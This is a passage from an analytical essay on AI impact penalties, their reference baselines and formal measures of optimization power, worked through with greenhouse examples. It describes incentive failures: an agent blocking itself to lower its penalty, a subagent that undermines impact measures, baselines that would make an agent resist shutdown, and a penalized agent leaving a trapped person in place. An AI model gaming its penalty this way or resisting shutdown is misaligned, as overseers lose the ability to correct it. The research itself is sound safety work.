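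The inaction baseline is also hard to use with standard reinforcement learning methods. These methods assume that the reward depends only on the current situation (the Markov property), but the penalty also depends on how many steps have passed since the start. Krakovna suggests drawing one state at random from a simulation of the idle agent and using it as the reference throughout, which requires only a model of what happens when the agent is idle. Another option is to compute a single penalty at the start by simulating the agent's whole policy and comparing it with inaction, which requires a complete model of the environment.

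### An agent that blocks its own way

In July 2020, Armstrong raised a different objection. He argued that impact penalties make agents time-inconsistent, meaning that they would give up reward to restrict their own later choices. In his example, from *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline*, a robot earns a reward the first time it stands on a blue button. Its penalty is based on attainable utility, with a single auxiliary reward for standing on a red button.

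The robot starts 7 steps from the red button. The direct route to the blue button takes 8 steps and passes within 3 steps of the red one. A detour takes 46 steps and stays between 7 and 30 steps from the red button. Armstrong uses letters for the buttons' point values. Suppose the red button is worth 1 point, the blue button is worth 3, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.8. At n steps from the red button, the robot could get 0.8ⁿ points from it.

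With the stepwise inaction baseline, the robot loses points whenever a step changes this amount. Along the direct route the distance falls from 7 to 3 and rises back to 7, so the total penalty is 2 × (0.8³ − 0.8⁷) ≈ 0.60. On the detour it is 2 × (0.8⁷ − 0.8³⁰) ≈ 0.42. (This leaves out a constant factor that depends on the length of the rollout.)

Now suppose the red button lies 3 squares south of the middle of the direct route, and the robot can, without using a turn, make itself unable to move south for the next 12 turns. It would then need at least 15 turns to reach the red button, so it receives a single penalty of 0.8⁷ − 0.8¹⁵ ≈ 0.17. While the block lasts, walking toward the blue button doesn't change how soon it could reach the red one, so it receives no further penalty.

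| What the robot does | Blue reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays where it is | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Takes the direct route | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.10 |
| Takes the detour | 0.00 | 0.42 | −0.42 |
| Blocks itself, then takes the direct route | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.33 |

The robot would give up as much as 0.33 points for the chance to block itself from moving south, even though it was never going to move south. The penalty depends on what the robot could have done, so it restricts actions that it wouldn't have taken.

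Armstrong first makes this charge against the stepwise inaction baseline, but he then applies it to the inaction and starting-state baselines, which the post's title names. In both reference states, the robot stands at its starting point, 7 steps from the red button. The penalty at each step is the gap between 0.8ⁿ and 0.8⁷, and these penalties total about 1.04 on the direct route. A robot that could keep the red button exactly 7 turns away throughout would incur no penalty.

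All three reference states have this fault, so it is a poor reason to prefer one of them. The fault comes from the deviation measure, which is based on what the agent can achieve. If the greenhouse penalty were a difference in degrees, a controller couldn't lower it by disabling one of its own settings. Turner, first author on the attainable utility method, agreed in a comment that other baselines can cause the same behavior, but added that it is sometimes welcome. An agent that restricts itself while pursuing its goal may gain a narrow ability instead of general power.

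A similar trick affects the baselines differently. Instead of restricting itself, an agent can build another agent, called a subagent. A greenhouse controller could install a second program to run the heater and then send no commands of its own. The second program would then run the heater whether or not the controller acts, so the stepwise inaction baseline includes its work in the reference state. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, also by Armstrong, concludes that with this baseline a subagent completely undermines every impact measure, even the list of billions of quantities from his earlier proposal. With the inaction baseline, the reference world contains no second program, so building a subagent doesn't weaken the measure, provided that the measure depends on the state of the world and not on what the first agent can do.

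### When doing nothing is unsafe or unpredictable

Amodei and colleagues had already noted that suddenly stopping can do harm, and Lindner and colleagues apply the point to a car on a highway, which will probably crash if its driver does nothing. With the stepwise inaction baseline, every step is compared with the start of a crash, so steering safely counts as a deviation from the reference state while letting the crash happen doesn't. The inaction baseline doesn't help either if the AI takes over from a human while the car is already moving. Lindner and colleagues consider designing safe baselines for continuous control an open problem.

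Nonlinear systems such as the weather pose another problem because tiny changes in them grow, as they can in SafeLife. Almost any action then makes the world very different from a single simulation in which the agent was idle. Lindner and colleagues argue that the agent will either do nothing or, if the designer lowers the weight on the penalty, act with too little restraint.

Suppose a controller can cool a greenhouse by opening a vent, which earns 5 points, or by running a machine that leaks poison into the village stream, which earns 6. Both disturb the air, which in a detailed enough simulation changes next month's weather from the idle case, so both have the maximum deviation of 10. With a penalty weight of β, the vent scores 5 − 10β, the machine scores 6 − 10β, and doing nothing scores 0. The controller does nothing when β is above 0.6 and runs the machine when β is below 0.6, so no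 value of β makes it open the vent.

The problem gets worse as the agent gets better at prediction, because a crude model wouldn't predict the change in the weather. Armstrong and Levinstein proposed describing the world more coarsely, but Lindner and colleagues reply that the differences can still show up in coarse features, such as whether it rains. A capable agent might also benefit from changing the description.

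Lindner and colleagues propose returning to Armstrong and Levinstein's comparison of probabilities. The vent would barely change the probability of rain next month, while the machine would make poisoned water much more likely. In 2021 Lindner and colleagues didn't know of anyone who had built a penalty based on this comparison. Wainwright and Eckersley had already compared distributions in SafeLife, but only to grade agents after training.

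### A policy in place of inaction

If doing nothing is unsafe, the designer can base the reference state on some other behavior, as Amodei and colleagues suggested. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), by Krakovna and four others, allows for this by comparing the agent with a baseline policy, a default course of action that may or may not be doing nothing. It also gives an exact test for interference. The test removes the task reward, leaving only the auxiliary reward meant to prevent side effects. If any policy then earns more than the baseline policy, the agent has an incentive to interfere. An agent with the starting-state penalty fails this test on the sushi belt, because it earns more by taking the dish than by standing still.

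The paper's own auxiliary reward credits the agent for still being able to complete other tasks in the same environment later. In its basic form, this reward also fails the test for most sets of possible future tasks. If a later task might require a dish of sushi, for example, the agent gains by keeping the dish from the customer. In the corrected version, as Naiff and Goel write it, the agent gets credit for each future task as if completing it took at least as many steps as it would from the baseline state. In the baseline state the customer has eaten the sushi, so the later task is impossible from there, and the agent gains nothing by saving the dish.

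Someone still has to supply the baseline policy. Lindner and colleagues note that experts can sometimes design one that is known to be safe, but this takes time and isn't always possible. Overman and Bayati let the designer specify a conservative action for each state. It may be the action with the least known harm, and it doesn't have to be a no-op.

A commenter under Krakovna's post asked whether a penalty should also account for how good or bad the default is, since hitting a pedestrian is a terrible default. Krakovna answered that the reference state describes what happens by default so that the agent isn't penalized for things it didn't cause. Specifying what should happen usually requires human input for each environment, which impact penalties are meant to avoid. Marklund and colleagues likewise say that this research uses baselines to measure impact, not to evaluate performance.

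Turner suggested training a "dumber" policy to represent what should normally happen, and using it in place of the no-op at each step. If this weaker policy stops at red lights, then at s₁ the reference state contains a living pedestrian. Running the light then incurs a 50-point penalty, and braking incurs none. If the rollouts also follow the weaker policy, there is also no penalty for setting off from A, so the car scores 50 by running the light and 99 by stopping. This fixes the red-light problem without bringing back the inaction baseline. But any bad habit of the weaker policy becomes part of the default, so if it sometimes runs red lights, the car would not be penalized for doing the same. Turner only sketched the idea in a comment and didn't test it.

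The same commenter proposed comparing both options with the present state, in which the pedestrian is alive, so that killing someone would be a bigger change than braking. Turner liked this idea but thought it would make agents resist shutdown. A running agent could earn a lot from its auxiliary rewards, while one that has been switched off can earn nothing, so allowing shutdown would count as an enormous impact. With an inaction baseline, the reference state is what happens if the agent does nothing. If someone is reaching for the switch, the agent ends up switched off in that state too, so accepting shutdown counts as no impact.

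Naiff and Goel suggest a compromise between the two inaction baselines. The agent commits to a plan for a limited number of steps, and the penalty compares the result with doing nothing for that period. A robot that opens the door has a reason to close it within the period, because then it has changed nothing. Undoing something that people have come to rely on could do serious harm, but the period is too short for that to happen. The penalty does not cover damage that appears after the period ends. The starting moment also matters, because if a new period begins when the car is already rolling toward the light, the pedestrian's death is again the default.

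### Still in use in 2025

None of these proposals has displaced the stepwise inaction baseline. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) chose it in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* for much the same reasons its supporters gave in 2019.

Their agent crosses a small grid to reach a goal and can smash the large vats in its way. In some versions, a person is trapped in one of the vats. In the simplest version, where nobody is trapped, an agent with only the task reward left about 4% of the vats standing at the end of training. Adding a penalty for losses of attainable utility relative to doing nothing raised this to 99.5%.

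The penalty did harm when the vat held a person. The agent with only the task reward freed the person 98.7% of the time because the vat was on its shortest route. With the penalty added, the rate fell to 0.3%. If the agent does nothing, the person stays in the vat, so leaving them there counts as having no impact. Tong and colleagues added another reward for improving the other person's situation, again measured against doing nothing, and the rate rose to 99.8%.

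These experiments don't test the objections from 2020. A vat breaks at once and the trapped person never moves, so no harm is delayed and the agent never has to undo its own work to prevent harm.

Much recent work on language model agents avoids choosing a reference state by checking each action before it happens. *Small agents should know what their tools do* lists several such guards. One, Progent, gives each call to an outside tool only the permissions it needs, and another, POLAR, blocks calls whose effects are hard to reverse.

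## Whether any baseline is objective

Checking each action against a list of permissions avoids reference states, but it doesn't measure how much a system shapes an outcome. For that we still need p, and the greenhouse has four values of it, from 1/64 with random heater settings to 15/16 with an ordinary thermostat. If one of these were the true default, the other three would be mistakes. Some commenters on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* doubted that a true default exists, because they thought p describes the person measuring.

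### Beliefs about what didn't happen

Garrett Baker raised the objection first, finding it strange that a program would look less like an optimizer to someone who understands how it works. Another participant developed the point.

1. Optimization power compares what happened with a baseline.
2. The baseline consists of things that didn't happen, with a probability for each.
3. The world goes only one way. Probabilities for the other ways express somebody's ignorance, and a person who knew everything would have no use for them.
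4. The score therefore depends on what the observer knows, so two observers can give the same system different scores.
5. How strongly a system steers the world shouldn't depend on who is watching.

If all of this is right, a score in bits measures the wrong thing. Baker compared using such a score to defining an atom by how well the hypothesis "an atom is here" predicts what we see, and doubted that this could lead to a theory of atoms. A defender answered that Yudkowsky's formula wasn't meant as a definition. On this view, optimization happens when a system's state moves up an ordering, and the bits measure how much of it happens, as length measures an object without defining it. The critics replied that the bits, unlike an object's length, seem to depend on the observer.

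Suppose, in the critic's taco example, that someone would end up with a taco by default half the time in Berkeley and one time in 1,024 in a desert. Getting one then scores 1 bit in Berkeley and 10 bits in the desert. These scores seem sensible, but the extra 9 bits come entirely from the 1/1,024 figure, and the critic asked how we are supposed to know it. That figure is a judgment about how hard it is to get a taco in a desert, which is roughly what we wanted to measure. The critic therefore called finding the default distribution the entire problem, but did expect a correct default to exist, as some mixture of facts about the world and facts about our beliefs.

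One reply is that the baseline stays fixed while we learn about the system. The tidying robot still scores 11 bits for the person who wrote its program, since the bits depend on what the room would be like without the robot. Ignorance about the system therefore doesn't matter, but ignorance about the baseline does. For a gardener who knows each night's weather in advance, the controller's bits have no finite average. The expected-utility difference still averages 3/8 against removal, even with complete knowledge, because it is 1 on a night when the controller saved the plants, −1 on a night when it ruined them, and 0 otherwise. The objection is therefore a bigger problem for the bits than for the baseline.

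Another reply is that a controlled experiment can replace imagination. If we leave a second greenhouse unheated for enough nights, anyone who counts the good nights will get a figure close to 1/2, whatever they believed beforehand. I think this defeats the claim that the baseline exists only in the mind, at least for events that we can repeat under similar conditions. But no experiment shows what to put in the second greenhouse. We could leave it without a controller, install an idle one, roll dice to control the heater, or fit a thermostat, and a skeptic could check the result in each case.

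Speed also depends on a reference. A passenger walking down the aisle of a train moves at 5 kilometers an hour relative to the train and at 105 relative to the track. Speed is still objective, because two people who agree on the reference will measure the same speed. The greenhouse figures of 3/8 and −1/16 are objective in the same sense, as long as whoever reports them also names the baseline.

The remaining reply, which used the example of unbroken physics, is that a measure with no stated baseline contains a hidden one. The commenter compared this to the dispute between Bayesian statisticians, who state their prior beliefs, and frequentists, who try to do without them but, in the commenter's view, end up with a prior anyway. The commenter allowed that a baseline may sometimes be objective, for example when we know that every outcome is equally possible.

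The claim is hard to prove, but we can test it on measures that seem to need no baseline. One participant hoped to define optimization through Kolmogorov complexity, though they were still working out the mathematics. An ice cube has a shorter description than the same amount of liquid water, whoever is observing it, so perhaps a system is being optimized whenever its state becomes simpler. By this definition, a frost that froze the water in the greenhouse soil would count as optimization, but a controller that kept the soil wet would not. The definition also compares the state with an earlier one, which serves as a baseline.

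Kosoy's preferred measure of agency is a harder case because it contains no probabilities. But its score depends on the language we use to describe policies, and choosing a language in which a policy has a short description has much the same effect as giving that policy a high default probability.

### Locating the agent before removing it

In 2023 Abram Demski raised a different problem, which would remain even if everyone agreed to use the removal baseline. He started from Yudkowsky's example of a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. Yudkowsky can predict that they will arrive without being able to predict any single turn. To score the friend in bits, we could use a baseline in which the car turns at random at each intersection. If there are five intersections with three exits each, and only one route leads to the airport, then the chance of arriving is p =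 1/243 and arriving scores about 7.9 bits.

That baseline doesn't match what anyone in the car believes. Yudkowsky is almost certain that they will arrive, whichever way the friend turns, so if we took p from his beliefs, it might be 0.99 and the score about 0.01 bits. To get 7.9 bits, we have to forget that the friend is trying to reach the airport while keeping everything else we know, including the streets and the car. Demski agreed that this is often easy, but he doubted that anyone could write a general procedure for it without including a way to detect agents, because we have to identify what belongs to the agent before we can forget it. He concluded that we can use the measure to check agents we have already found, but not to find them.

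*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that whether something is an agent at all depends on several choices by whoever is asking. The first is where to draw the boundary between the agent and its surroundings. The paper borrows an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a person feels their way with a stick that can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. The greenhouse has the same ambiguity. Suppose the heater contains a simple thermostat that takes over when no controller is connected. If we remove only the controller's box, p is 15/16 and the controller made things worse by 1/16. If we remove the heater as well, p is 1/2 and the controller made things better by 3/8.

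Abel and colleagues say we make the same kind of choice when we decide which variables to use in tracing the source of an action, which goals count as meaningful, and which changes in behavior count as adapting. For example, a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C behaves exactly like a device with the goal "set the room to 20°C", so we have to decide whether that goal counts. They think it is unclear how to choose among these frames, although they mention Dennett's criterion of usefulness as a candidate. Their argument is philosophical, with a formal proof left to later work, and it doesn't show that all frames are equally good.

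Altair's counterfactual optimization, from *draft the optimization toolbox*, offers a way around Demski's problem without removing anything, by subtracting an average over many starting states. A commenter on Demski's post defended this approach, arguing that the agent may be somewhere in that average, but the other cases dilute it, so nobody has to define the agent's boundary. The commenter accepted that we still have to choose how to weight the cases, but didn't consider this a defect, since optimization only means something relative to some other expectation. Demski agreed that we can avoid removing the agent, but he wanted a baseline that nobody has to construct.

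### Judging a system by one's own beliefs

Demski proposes endorsement as a replacement. Alice endorses Bob's belief if she would adopt it on learning what it is. Suppose both think a coin toss is 50–50, and then Bob looks at the coin. Alice hasn't seen it, but if she learned that Bob was now sure of heads, she would be too. She only has to think that Bob is better informed than she is, not that he is infallible.

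Choices work in the same way. Let U be some goal, such as keeping the plants alive. Alice endorses Bob as an optimizer of U if, for every choice a that Bob might make,

the choice Alice would make in pursuit of U, once she knew that Bob had chosen a, is also a

Alice can see that a burglar is good at opening safes without sharing the burglar's goal. It is enough that she would copy whatever the burglar did if she wanted a safe open.

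To apply this to the greenhouse, suppose that half the nights are cold enough to need heating, and that the controller chooses correctly on 7 out of 8 nights of either kind. A gardener who is away from home knows nothing about tonight's weather. If she learned that the controller had turned the heater on, she would put the chance of a cold night at 7/8 and would turn it on too. If she learned that the controller had left it off, she would leave it off. So she endorses the controller using only her actual beliefs, without imagining a greenhouse that lacks it.

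The drawback is that endorsement gives only a yes or a no, while optimization power gives a number. Demski partly makes up for this by asking which of two agents' choices Alice would follow if she knew both. Suppose the thermostat is right on 15 nights out of 16 and its mistakes are independent of the controller's. If the controller's choice is "on" and the thermostat's is "off", the odds of a cold night are 7 to 15, so the gardener leaves the heater off. If the choices are reversed, she turns it on. She follows the thermostat both times, and in that sense she ranks it higher.

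These rankings can be inconsistent, as a commenter showed with an example adapted here to thermostats. Suppose an old thermostat is wrong a quarter of the time and a new one is wrong one time in a hundred, independently. A third device outputs "on" exactly when the new thermostat is wrong, and otherwise "off". The gardener follows the new thermostat over the old one, and the old one over the third device, which by itself gives her no information about the weather. But when she sees the outputs of the new thermostat and the third device together, she sometimes does the opposite of what the new thermostat indicates. Demski accepted the example and wondered whether some other comparison would give a consistent ranking.

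Another commenter objected that children are clearly agents, even though the commenter does everything more competently than they do. Demski answered that children pursuing their own goals surprise him often enough to pass his test. For harder cases, he proposed judging from the standpoint of an observer with less information or less time to think. This again relies on invented beliefs, although milder ones than the belief that a friend turns at random.

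Endorsement also doesn't measure how much a system changed anything. In a climate with no cold nights, a switch welded to "off" always matches the choice the gardener would make, so it passes, even though the plants would do just as well without it. Demski's test depends on the observer by design. A gardener standing at the thermometer with a good forecast may have no reason to copy the controller, while one who is away from home does. The test doesn't require forgetting the agent, but it won't satisfy anyone who wants a measure that is independent of the observer.

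### Six conditions and what they leave

A different approach is to list the conditions any good measure should meet and see which measures satisfy them. In 2023, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel set six such conditions for measures that take as inputs the default distribution p, the distribution pₐ that an action produces, and a utility function u.

The score should be continuous, meaning that a tiny change in any probability or utility changes it only a little. Expected bits do not meet this condition. Suppose three outcomes have utilities 0, 3 and 4 and equal default probabilities. A system that always achieves the middle outcome scores 0.58 bits. If we slowly raise the worst outcome's utility toward 3, the score stays at 0.58 until the two utilities are equal, then drops to 0.

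**Invariance under scaling.** Multiplying every utility by the same positive number should leave the score alone, because the preferences are the same.

The measure should also be invariant under translation, meaning that adding a constant to every utility should not change it. In these terms, Altair's formula divides the expected-utility difference by the absolute value of the default expected utility. With removal as the baseline, the controller scores 3/8 ÷ 1/2 = 0.75. Adding 1 to both utilities lowers the score to 3/8 ÷ 3/2 = 0.25.

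**Zero for unchanged expected utility.** A system whose expected utility equals the default's should score 0.

**Strict monotonicity.** If one action has a higher expected utility than another, it should have a higher score.

**Convex-linearity** requires that if a fair coin decides between two actions, the score is the average of their scores. This holds whenever each outcome has its own score and an action's score is the expected value of those scores, as with expected bits.

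The theorem is that a measure meets all six conditions if and only if it has the form

score = c × (expected utility under pₐ − expected utility under p)

where c is a positive number that may depend, continuously, on p and u but not on the action. (Strictly, we have to exclude utility functions that rate all outcomes equally. Shrinking a utility function toward that case mustn't change the score, yet the score has to be 0 when it gets there.)

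Convex-linearity means that each outcome x has a score f(x), and that an action's score is the average of f under pₐ. Strict monotonicity implies that f ranks all gambles between outcomes in the same order as u. By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, two functions that rank all gambles the same way differ only in scale and zero point, so f(x) = c × u(x) + d. An action that produces exactly the default distribution must score 0, so d is −c times the default expected utility. Substituting f into the average gives the formula. The invariance conditions ensure that c adjusts when someone rescales u. Conversely, any formula of this form with a suitable c meets all six conditions.

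The default distribution therefore sets the zero point, and it may also set the unit through c. It can't change which of two systems did better, because the same p goes into both scores. With expected bits, it can. When the utilities were 0, 3 and 4 and the default probabilities were equal, the gambling system scored higher than the reliable one. With default probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the reliable system scores higher, with 3.32 bits to the gambling system's 2.16.

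The unit can still make a large difference to how impressive a number looks. The simplest choice is to divide by the gap between the best and worst utilities. Commenters under the earlier post suggested dividing by the most that anyone could gain over the default, so that a perfect system scores 1, or by the standard deviation of utility under the default. Both fit the formula unless the divisor is zero, for example because the default always succeeds.

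| Baseline for the greenhouse | Best–worst gap as the unit | Possible gain as the unit | Standard deviation as the unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| No-op | 0.81 | 0.87 | 3.36 |
| Random | 0.86 | 0.87 | 6.93 |
| Thermostat | −0.06 | −1 | −0.26 |

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel also wanted a measure that would teach us something expected utility doesn't. They took the theorem as fairly strong evidence that no measure meeting the six conditions will do so. A critic questioned the conditions instead. Suppose someone who wants money could either take a menial job or rob a person at gunpoint and get away with it, and the job pays more. Strict monotonicity gives the job the higher score, although the robbery is surely harder to pull off. The reply was that perhaps we only want to credit useful optimization. I think this is a disagreement about which quantity "optimization"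 should name. Someone who wants to measure difficulty has to give up strict monotonicity, and probably the zero condition as well.

### The least change that does as well

Scott Garrabrant, an AI safety researcher, proposed a measure of optimization that gives up convex-linearity but keeps the other properties. It starts from disturbance, which is how far an action moves the world from the default, for better or worse. The amount of optimization is the smallest disturbance that would have achieved a result at least as good.

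Disturbance could mean several things, and the proposal uses Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

D(P‖Q) = sum over all outcomes x of P(x) × log₂( P(x) ÷ Q(x) )

KL divergence is 0 when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise, and its value depends on their order. *The Role of Entropy in Guiding a Connection Prover* (2021), a paper on automated theorem proving, has an example with five options. P gives 0.5 and 0.47 to two of them, Q gives 0.96 to the first of these, and every other probability is 0.01. With natural logarithms, D(P‖Q) is about 1.5 and D(Q‖P) is about 0.6. D(P‖Q) is infinite if P gives some probability to an outcome that has probability 0 under Q.

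In the formula that MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel give for Garrabrant's idea, the default comes first:

score = the smallest D(p‖p′) over all distributions p′ with at least as much expected utility as pₐ

This order causes two problems. A controller that succeeds every night would score infinitely many bits against any default that sometimes fails, even one that succeeds on 99 nights out of 100. Impossible outcomes also affect the score. Suppose we add a miraculous harvest with utility 1,000 and default probability 0. A p′ that gives this harvest a probability of 0.0004 has as much expected utility as the controller and is almost identical to the default, so the controller's score against removal falls from 0.60 bits to about 0.0005. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel had rejected their own hybrid measure for this kind of fault.

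Putting the new distribution first, as D(p′‖p), avoids both problems. The harvest would now add infinitely many bits, so the smallest disturbance never uses it. A perfect controller scores −log₂ p, which is Yudkowsky's figure. This order also fits the meaning of optimization better, since making unlikely things likely is close to what we mean by the word. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training language models, KL in this order heavily penalizes a new model for giving substantial probability to things that the original model considered unlikely. The swap has drawbacks at the extremes, where two different systems can both score infinity, and where a perfect system's score jumps if a second outcome becomes equally good.

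With only two outcomes, p′ has to be the controller's own distribution, because any other distribution that does at least as well is further from the default. For removal, the score is

7/8 × log₂( 7/8 ÷ 1/2 ) + 1/8 × log₂( 1/8 ÷ 1/2 ) = 0.706 − 0.25 ≈ 0.46 bits

When a system does worse than the default, the measure runs backwards. It takes the smallest disturbance that would turn the system's results into something as good as the default, and gives it a minus sign. Against the thermostat, we have to raise the controller from 7/8 to 15/16:

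−[ 15/16 × log₂( 15/16 ÷ 7/8 ) + 1/16 × log₂( 1/16 ÷ 1/8 ) ] = −(0.093 − 0.0625) ≈ −0.03 bits

| Baseline | Expected bits | Smallest disturbance, default first | Smallest disturbance, new distribution first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | 0.875 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| No-op | 3.5 | 2.49 | 2.97 |
| Random | 5.25 | 2.84 | 4.71 |
| Thermostat | 0.08 | −0.04 | −0.03 |

Both versions of Garrabrant's measure have the right sign against the thermostat, where expected bits are positive. They also give 0 when the default succeeds on 7/8 of nights, instead of the leftover 0.17. But as p approaches 0 and the default becomes very bad, the version with the default first never exceeds 3 bits for this controller, while the other grows without limit.

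The minimum matters once there are three outcomes. Suppose their utilities are 0, 3 and 4 and their default probabilities are equal. A system that always achieves the middle outcome moves the distribution by log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. But we could reach the same expected utility of 3 by tilting the default slightly toward the better outcomes, to probabilities of about 0.16, 0.36 and 0.48. This takes 0.12 bits, so the system scores 0.12. The rest of its disturbance was unnecessary for that expected utility. The gambling system scores −0.02, in line with its lower expected utility.

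Without the minimum, KL is a poor measure of optimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) warns against using it to compare methods of training a model toward a reward, because some changes to a model increase its KL from the original without affecting the reward, while tiny, well-aimed changes can greatly alter its behavior. Armstrong and Levinstein rejected plain KL for their impact penalty because the AI always switches on in one of their two worlds and never in the other, which makes the divergence between them infinite. They thought that some bounded measure of divergence might work instead. Garrabrant's minimum avoids this problem, because p′ can be a world where nobody switched the AI on and things went better by luck.

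If we give up convex-linearity, the score of a random mix of two systems is no longer the average of their scores. Suppose the gardener tosses a coin each evening and either runs the controller or leaves the greenhouse without one. The plants are then safe on 11/16 of nights, which scores 0.10 bits against removal, less than half the 0.23 we would get by averaging 0.46 and 0. We also can't assign bits to a single night's result, only to the whole distribution of results.

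Like any other measure, Garrabrant's needs a default distribution, and it must be very precise. If the miraculous harvest has a default probability of one in a trillion instead of 0, moving a probability of 0.0004 onto it takes only about 0.01 bits. With the new distribution first, the controller's score against removal then falls from 0.46 to 0.01, even though the controller behaves as before and the plants survive on the same nights. To rule this out, a gardener would have to know that the chance of a miraculous harvest is exactly zero, which no number of nights in an unheated greenhouse could establish.
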